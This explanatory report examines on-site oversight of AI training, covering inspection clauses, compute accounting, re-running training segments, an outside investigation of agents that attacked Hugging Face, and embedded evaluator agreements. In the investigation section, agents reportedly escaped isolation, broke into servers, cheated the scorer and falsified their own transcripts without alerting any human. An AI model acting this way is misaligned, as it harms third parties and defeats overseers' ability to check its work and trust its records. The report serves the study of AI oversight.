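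These inspectors may not unduly delay the work, so the clause creates no hold point. The government's main power is to reject faulty goods or have the supplier correct them. The supplier remains responsible for any fault found before acceptance, even if an inspector watched the work. After acceptance, the government loses most of its rights, except in cases of fraud or hidden defects.

The exception for hidden defects could matter a great deal in AI, since a model may behave badly only in situations that nobody tested. But a supplier might argue that a customer with an observer beside the engineers could have found the defect, so it was not hidden. BP had a related problem after Macondo, when the court used the knowledge of BP's representative against the company.

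Training a model for a customer is more like providing a service than delivering goods. The equivalent clause for services, FAR's *52.246–4 Inspection of Services—Fixed-Price* (1996), also gives the government a right to inspect whenever and wherever practicable during the contract. A FAR version for contracts that reimburse the supplier's costs adds the right to inspect the plants of any subcontractor working on the contract. That right might cover a rented data centre, although a compute provider with thousands of customers could deny being anyone's subcontractor.

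Agencies have much weaker rights when they buy something that companies also sell to the public. FAR's *12.208 Contract quality assurance* directs them to rely on the contractor for all inspection and testing of commercial services before delivery. For commercial products, they may inspect during production only if that is customary in the market. No such custom exists in AI yet, though placements like METR's at Anthropic might eventually help establish one. FAR's *12.402 Acceptance* leaves some room for exceptions, since it states that the usual reliance on a contractor's assurances suits simple purchases and that complex products may need other procedures.

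Much therefore depends on how an agency classifies its purchase. A subscription to an existing chatbot is clearly commercial, but a model that a company trains for one agency is harder to classify. The Pentagon also buys many prototypes through agreements called "other transactions", which fall outside the FAR and contain whatever inspection rights the two sides negotiate. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced proposed rewrites of the FAR in June, with two more packages to come, so the wording of these clauses may change.

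### What AI and cloud contracts provide

The General Services Administration published two drafts of its clause for buying AI, in March and June 2026. The March draft, *552.239-7001 Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government ownership of any customised model that a supplier trained or fine-tuned for it, while the supplier kept the base model. Officials could have tested the deployed system at any time with their own benchmarks, requested existing documents about the supplier's testing, and stopped using the system if it performed badly. But the draft gave them no right to attend the customised model's training.

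Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft kept the right to run unannounced tests. They also point out that some firms in the supply chain may have no contract with the government and may not know they are serving it, which would make it hard to place an observer with them.

CoreWeave has published redacted versions of two of its largest contracts, its 2025 *Master Services Agreements* with OpenAI and Meta. The published text of the OpenAI agreement contains no right to place an observer at either company, and the Meta agreement does not appear to contain one either. Some passages are blacked out, and most contracts of this kind never become public, so private arrangements may exist.

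The OpenAI contract would also make it hard for OpenAI's customers to send an observer to the data centre. Under the contract, what either company learns about the other "through inspection or observation" may be confidential, and only people who need that information to carry out the contract can have access to it. A customer's observer would probably need permission from both companies.

The closest precedent in cloud computing is probably European financial law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' contracts for critical technology services to give the bank and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. These rights concern security and reliability, and they cover visits more clearly than a permanent post. Still, they show that large cloud companies can accept inspection when the law makes it a condition of serving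 an industry.

Without such a law, an AI customer would have to write its own terms. "Access to the training run" would be too vague, because it could mean a tour of the data hall or a login to the code. Judging by the Boeing door plug case, the terms should probably also cover the engineers' informal messages.

### What each position shows

The table lists five places where an observer could look for evidence.

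| Position | What an observer can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The building: chips, power and cooling | How much computing the site can do, and roughly how busy it is | Whose work it is and what any model is learning |
| The network | Whether many machines are working on one job, and how much data leaves the site | What the data contains, unless the observer can read it |
| The job scheduler | Who started each job, when, and on how many chips | Whether the job did what its label says |
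| The training code and data | What the engineers meant the model to learn, and how they rewarded it | Whether this code and data produced the final model, and what the model learned from them |
| The saved model | How the model behaves in tests | How it behaves elsewhere, and why |

An observer in the building can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with purchase records, and work out the most computing the site could do. Power meters give an idea of how hard the chips are working. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the observer can check the meter readings against the cooling system's records.

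Observers can also infer something about the type of work from the pattern of power use. Pre-training keeps the load fairly steady for weeks, whereas demand from users tends to rise during the day and fall at night. But training a model on chemistry papers takes about as much power as training it on novels, so observers could not tell what it is learning even from perfect power records.

Post-training is harder to recognise from outside. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering users does. Heim and colleagues judged in early 2024 that compute providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference (running a finished model). Developers were not yet putting much computing power into reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference and is likely to be harder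 to classify.

Network traffic shows which machines are working together. In pre-training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then exchange their results, so the traffic comes in regular bursts. An observer who could see only the timing and volume of the traffic might still distinguish one large run from many small ones, which matters when a rule applies to the computing used for a single model. A device called a network tap could also copy the data that passes between chips, so that software could compare it with the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that engineers could add such devices to existing machines, but lists analysing the copied data as an unsolved research problem.

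The job scheduler is the software that assigns work to machines. Its log may be the most useful single record for an observer with little time, because it connects chip activity to people who can answer questions. If engineers restart a run from an earlier checkpoint, the log should show it in a line or two, and the observer can ask why. However, a job's label is only what somebody typed, so the observer would still have to read the code to check what the job does.

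The log may not be at the data centre either. OpenAI rents "bare metal" from CoreWeave, which means whole machines on which the customer installs and manages its own software. The customer would normally run the scheduler too, so an observer who wanted the log would have to get it from OpenAI.

The code and data are the best evidence of what the engineers were trying to teach the model. They include the mixture of texts, the reinforcement learning environments and the graders. A skilled observer could read an important grader in an afternoon, but could not read all the data. Reading ten trillion words at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take one person about 76,000 years.

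Random samples of the data can reveal common problems but usually miss rare ones. If one document in a million should not be there, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of including one. An observer who knows what to look for can search the whole dataset, but will miss problems that nobody thought to search for.

The saved model is the only one of the five that shows what the training achieved. A customer can test it after delivery without an observer, but an observer with access to the checkpoints can test them during the run and compare the results. If a model starts to cheat on coding tasks between one day's checkpoint and the next, the engineers only have to examine that day's data and environments. If they had only the final model, they would have to search several months' worth and might never find the cause.

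Comparing records from different positions can reveal problems that no single record shows. If the scheduler lists 10,000 chips as idle for a week while the power meters show the whole site at full load, the difference needs to be explained. Somebody must be assigned to make these comparisons, which was nobody's job at Boeing's factory.

An observer can also ask people questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways to check compliance, each meant to work without the others. Three rely on equipment (security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors for things like power) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies). Governments could start using the human methods with fairly little preparation, but without much more research, a determined state could probably get around the equipment. It is unclear how well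 the human methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

A data centre's own staff are already on site, so a government might not need to send anyone. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compared this to the duties of banks, which must check who their customers are and ask about suspicious payments, and of airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding.

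They describe four roles. Providers would protect models and data from theft, record who used how much computing power, check customers' reports against their actual activity, and cut off customers who broke the rules. For example, a law might require developers to notify the government before training a model above a certain size. A developer renting a large cluster might tell the provider it planned to train several small models. The provider would compare this with billing records and telemetry, ask the developer to explain any discrepancy, and report the case to the regulator if the explanation was inadequate. The provider could also refuse to supply the chips for a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government, which would create a hold point before training began.

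The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these duties to cover American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the extension.

Heim and colleagues thought that providers could measure the computing used in a large run and verify a large customer's identity. But without seeing the customer's code and data, a provider could not check the training data or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. Confidential computing might eventually change this. It runs a program in a protected part of the chip, which can then issue a signed statement of which program ran without revealing its contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that such features will give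 the most precise checks in the long run, but warns that a government would have to trust the companies that design and make the chips.

CoreWeave's contracts suggest that the legal obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave may collect statistics only about its own service, such as error rates and capacity use, and these must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data. The Meta contract lets CoreWeave monitor and log Meta's use of the service more broadly. An observer at a single provider might therefore learn more about one customer than about another.

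The contracts also limit the provider's power to stop the work. CoreWeave can physically disconnect OpenAI's machines, but the contract allows suspension only in a few cases, such as unpaid bills, agreed maintenance, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. If OpenAI used the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave could claim compensation for any resulting losses but could not end the contract for that reason. A provider in this position could not enforce safety rules on its own initiative. A law that gave a regulator the power to order a suspension would probably solve the problem, because the contract already allows suspension in response to such an order.

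Providers also have financial reasons to be lenient with their customers. CoreWeave's shares rose 11% on the day it announced the Anthropic deal, and few companies would be eager to report a customer that valuable. When the developer owns the data centre, as Google and Meta often do, the provider would be reporting on its own company. Heim and colleagues say the rules should cover this internal use too, but do not claim that it would be simple. An outside observer would probably add more there than at an independent provider, whose staff do not work for the developer.

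### Re-running parts of a training run

Logs and declarations can be wrong, so an observer who has only read them can't be sure that the declared data and code produced the model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test this, in which chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the parameters in their memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep a full record of each run, including the data, code, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each one came from.

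The inspectors repeat short parts of the run to test whether the record is accurate. They load one checkpoint, apply the declared code to the data the developer says came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. If the two match closely, the record for that stretch is probably accurate. The inspectors can choose the stretches at random after the run has ended, which reduces the observer effect.

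If a run lasts 100 days and the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, the checkpoints divide the run into 2,400 segments. Re-running 24 of them would take 1% of the original computation. On a cluster one-fiftieth the size, each segment would take 50 hours, so the whole check would take 50 days.

| Segments with a false record | Chance of finding at least one with 24 re-runs | Chance with 60 re-runs |
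|---|---|---|
| 120 of 2,400 (5%) | 71% | 95% |
| 24 of 2,400 (1%) | 21% | 45% |
| 1 of 2,400 | 1% | 2.5% |

Re-running is therefore a good way to expose a record that is false throughout, but it is likely to miss one short departure from the record. It would also miss training that used neither the declared checkpoints nor the chips the inspectors sampled.

The comparison is not exact either. Chips round their results, so a different chip, or the same chips adding numbers in a different order, will produce slightly different parameters. Inspectors have to accept these small differences but still be able to detect a real change. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts involve chance and may depend on outside software, so the developer would have to record those attempts as well as the data.

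Research since 2023 has dealt mainly with where to do the re-running and what could go wrong with it. Rival states would not want to hand each other their data and code, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for small clusters that both sides can physically secure. It also lists how to detect code and data designed to mislead the check as an open problem. The 2026 study that matched chips' electrical current to recordings of declared work could help inspectors choose segments, starting with the hours in which the current looked unusual. This is only a suggestion, because the study tested a detector and not a complete inspection.

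A customer may have an easier time than a rival state, because it can sign a confidentiality agreement and may already own some of the data. The US Department of Energy, for example, could repeat parts of Arcee's training on its own supercomputers if the two agreed to share the checkpoints, code and data. The department's scientists would still have to allow for differences between its chips and Arcee's.

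Even a perfect match shows only that the declared ingredients produced the declared model. If a grader rewards cheating, re-running the segment will reproduce the reward and the cheating, so somebody still has to read the grader.

### How much computing a small error can cover

Compute accounting compares declared work with what the chips could have done. Its weakness is that a small percentage of a very large number is still large. Take a data centre with 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, that run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of full speed. Engineers call this last figure utilisation. The total is

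50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

If the accounts are accurate to 3%, they leave about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations unexplained. That is half the 10<sup>25</sup> training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. It is equivalent to 1,500 of the 50,000 chips working on something else for the whole period, or all of them doing so for three days.

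The gap grows with the size of the site and the length of the period, while the legal threshold is fixed. Over a full year at the same data centre, 3% is about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly twice the threshold. The accounts would have to be accurate to about 1.6% to keep the unexplained part below the threshold. Faster chips make this harder because they perform more operations in each unexplained hour.

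An accuracy of 3% may also be optimistic. An observer can count chips and hours almost exactly, but utilisation is much harder to establish. If the true figure is 42% and the observer believes it is 40%, the total is 5% too low from that error alone. Low utilisation is normal, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from one another. To judge whether 40% is reasonable for a particular training run, the observer needs to know how fast a well-written program could have run on that cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this calculation among the unsolved research problems.

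Some of the most important training is far too small to show up in these accounts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The data centre in the example could do that in five minutes, and the resulting model might refuse fewer dangerous requests or behave differently with certain users. An observer would be much more likely to learn about the fine-tuning from the job log, or from the engineer who ran it, than from the power meters.

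## Outside investigators inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers worked inside OpenAI at its invitation, using the company's own records to study an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face. The attack was over before they arrived, and none of them represented a customer or a government. Their report is still useful for assessing on-site access because it describes in unusual detail which records they received, when they received them, and what went wrong in the analysis.

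### The attack and the invitation

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, reached the internet, and found exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced the link on 21 July.

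On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour. METR sent two people and Redwood one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions the investigators agreed with OpenAI. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed.

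OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, its planned remedies, and how training had produced the behaviour.

METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also interviewed nine researchers. They could not run the unreleased research model that had powered about 95% of the agents they studied. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too.

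OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version included more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI let them print 30 word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text.

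### How two days became six

OpenAI and the investigators had planned one two-day visit, but the investigators made three visits, mainly because they kept finding gaps in the records. The most important records were the transcripts, each of which contains one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Records supplied | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board, with 1.2 million entries, late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
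| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | Most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | Nearly complete for the message board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how much this missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

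With the fuller set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely agent. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any observer with two records that should match could use the same method.

The investigators had asked for a broader set of data on 3 August, and OpenAI had declined because collecting it would take too long. The investigators were willing to publish without it if they could describe what was missing. This probably gave them some bargaining power, since a report describing large gaps would have been awkward for OpenAI.

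The period under investigation was the 18 days from 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. For the first 11 days, they therefore relied mostly on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

### What the investigators added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part.

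OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but the investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had already worked out how to generate the answer to any task. Their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how an agent had obtained its answer.

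The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, and about 60 as having this as their main motive. For roughly 30, the main motive was to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the messages on the board support the general conclusion. A company can protect itself against agents that only want to steal answers by guarding the answers better, but an agent that wants to deceive whoever checks its work is a problem for every check the company runs, including those by outside observers.

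The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to alert a human. They found none, although between three and six briefly considered it and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part in the attack.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The investigators did not reproduce the prompt either, but they reported that it clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Vague instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the cheating.

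OpenAI could answer some questions that the investigators could not. It reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the board. It also reviewed the main model's training and found that cheating became more common as training went on. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

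### An OpenAI model did most of the reading

Three people could not have read the transcripts in six days. OpenAI redacted some details of their length, but many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person roughly 65 years to read full-time.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, much of which the investigators had to accept without checking.

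GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say their method would not have withstood deliberate deception by the model. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

The investigators caught ordinary mistakes by the analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

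Like the visiting team at Davis-Besse, the investigators had to rely on summaries to choose what to read, and one of the models under investigation wrote theirs. Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it. Checking a random sample by hand would also help, though the investigators found short extracts hard to understand without reading much of the surrounding text.

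Using AI for the analysis also made the investigators more dependent on OpenAI. The company had to switch off safety filters that were interfering with their work. At their request, it raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. An observer whose contract guaranteed access to the records, but not to the computing power to analyse them, could be unable to finish the job.

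### Some of the records were false

Some agents had altered the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. These transcripts include commands the agent did not run or results its commands did not produce. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about from other evidence.

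The agents' reasoning suggested an intent to deceive the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of an intent to deceive people. This is an unusual observer effect. Fishing crews may fish differently when an observer is aboard, whereas these agents tried to change the record because they expected it to be checked.

A more skilful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators thought it unlikely that this had happened, because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality and found none. They also found no agent that had succeeded in changing earlier parts of its transcript, but they could not rule out either possibility. They also could not be certain that the message board had not been altered, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it.

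OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless OpenAI meant different logs from those it gave the investigators. Neither report resolves this.

People falsify records too, but Boeing's inspectors could check the false entry about the rivets against the metal, while the investigators at OpenAI could only compare records with one another. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, where some of them described their successful tests. They also discussed the methods on the message board. The transcripts matched Hugging Face's own evidence of when it cut off the agents' access. An observer in an AI project would be wise to ask for at least one record that the agents under study cannot change, ideally one kept by another organisation.

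### How many transcripts an observer needs to read

Even with honest records, rare behaviour is easy to miss. If one transcript in 1,000 shows a behaviour, the chance that *n* random transcripts include at least one case is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. For 200 transcripts, that is 18%. An observer who wants a 95% chance needs to read about 3,000.

The last column of the table gives figures for the case in which agents have hidden the behaviour in half of the transcripts where it occurred, so only one transcript in 2,000 still shows it.

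| Random transcripts read | Chance of seeing a case if the records are honest | Chance if half the cases are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

If agents hid half the cases, the observer would need about 6,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they hid every case, no number would be enough. The observer would also need about 6,000 if the records were accurate but the model reading them missed half the cases. An observer can't easily tell how many cases are hidden or missed, so finding nothing in 3,000 transcripts is weaker evidence than the 95% figure implies.

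The formula also requires a random sample. OpenAI's first 285 transcripts were well suited to looking for known steps of the attack, but they could not show how common anything was. In their first searches for deception, the investigators looked at 10 to 30 transcripts. A random sample of 30 would have only a 3% chance of including a behaviour found in one in 1,000 transcripts. By the last visit, the investigators could run 12 different searches across the whole set. That removed the sampling problem for agents that had used the board, but not for the tens of thousands of others in the same experiments.

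### Independence on OpenAI's terms

Critics have argued that OpenAI's terms prevented real independence. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, agreed the questions and supplied the data and the model that analysed it. It could redact the result, and it can decide whom to invite after the next incident. Speaking more generally, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", and that AI companies' control over access gives the companies leverage over what gets reported. By comparison, the accident investigators at the NTSB did not need Boeing's permission to investigate the door plug or publish what they found.

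Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were conscious that they might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. But they stand by their conclusions, and praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way.

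The admission is candid, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. The report's content is better evidence of independence. It contradicts OpenAI on the motive, documents the falsified transcripts and explains in detail why some of its own findings may be wrong, and a report fully controlled by OpenAI would probably not have done all three.

The limits on scope seem to have done more damage than the redactions. Readers can see most redactions, but they may never notice a question the investigators were not allowed to ask. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, one day into the period the investigators were studying, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board during an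 ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made some fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July.

These facts come from OpenAI's report. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but no outsider had a mandate to ask why the staff on call let the test continue. The most useful findings from the Macondo and Davis-Besse investigations concerned people who had seen a warning and accepted an explanation for it. The OpenAI investigation covered the agents' reasoning in great detail but left out the staff's reasoning.

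### METR's proposal for fuller investigations

METR described a more thorough kind of investigation in July, before its work at OpenAI began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. The proposal responded to more than one case, as METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

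Under the proposal, investigators would find out what happened and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the training and judge whether the company's remedies would work. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

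At OpenAI, the investigators had the interviews and, by the end, nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the main model, so they could not test how its agents would have behaved if, for example, every task had been possible. OpenAI's finding that its training had rewarded cheating is plausible, but the investigators could not test it because they did not have the training data.

METR also suggests experiments in which a developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This would give much stronger evidence of a cause than reading transcripts, but repeating a large training run is expensive, so such experiments are probably realistic only for smaller models or short stretches of training.

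The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits the narrower kind, and the investigators call their answers preliminary. AI companies have since agreed to standing placements for evaluators, who might start faster because they would already know the systems and the staff. They would still need permission to examine the training data and the company's decisions.

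## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside specialists work inside their companies on a continuing basis. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed the idea in an essay and, according to Reuters, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". That would have gone well beyond the access given in August to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who received transcripts chosen by OpenAI.

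By early December, six METR employees were working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI calls "embedded assessors", are outside specialists who test a company's models and examine its safety practices from inside. They do not represent a customer, a government or a treaty partner. Their terms therefore show how much the two companies will concede when they are free to refuse, and a customer offering a large contract might get more.

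### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, answered the pledges with an open letter on 18 September. The signatories of the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, who had a direct interest in the terms.

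The letter sets five conditions. AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only for reasons such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report.

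The letter's last condition is that evaluators should have the same access to systems, data and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff one to one. The letter makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

### Bargaining over publication

The companies had publicly agreed to much of this, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

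Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

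A right to redact can still seriously weaken a report. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A company could then redact the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place.

The companies also discussed two measures against leaks. One was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked, though staff would probably speak less freely with a colleague listening. The other was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. This might protect secrets fairly well, but would make it harder to compare companies.

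The terms of a test at OpenAI that summer are a baseline for judging the later agreements. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The October and November agreements all have better terms for the evaluators, at least on disclosing redactions.

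### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's placement on 15 October. The six METR employees there have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR may assess Anthropic's models, incidents and practices, which is a broader assignment than any at OpenAI.

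Anthropic cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the scope, access and limits of the work.

Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. UA.News instead describes them as grounds for redaction, in which case METR might be able to read about them but not publish what it read. The difference matters most for architecture, because a network's design can affect how easily people can follow the model's reasoning. An evaluator who knew nothing about the design could still notice in tests that the reasoning had become harder to follow, but would have trouble explaining why.

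METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Third-tier evaluators also have employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second tier.

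SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic published in August, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be tactful in the first review.

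Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September. Its planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. At the time, Anthropic was still working out what access Faculty would have and how it would report, and in October it said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage. Whether Faculty would meet the Forum's first condition depends partly on what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

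### How the terms compare

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms of their agreements in some detail, so the table compares those two agreements with METR's placement at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
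|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Roughly those of the risk assessment teams | Agreed models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
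| Internal messages | Not reported | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
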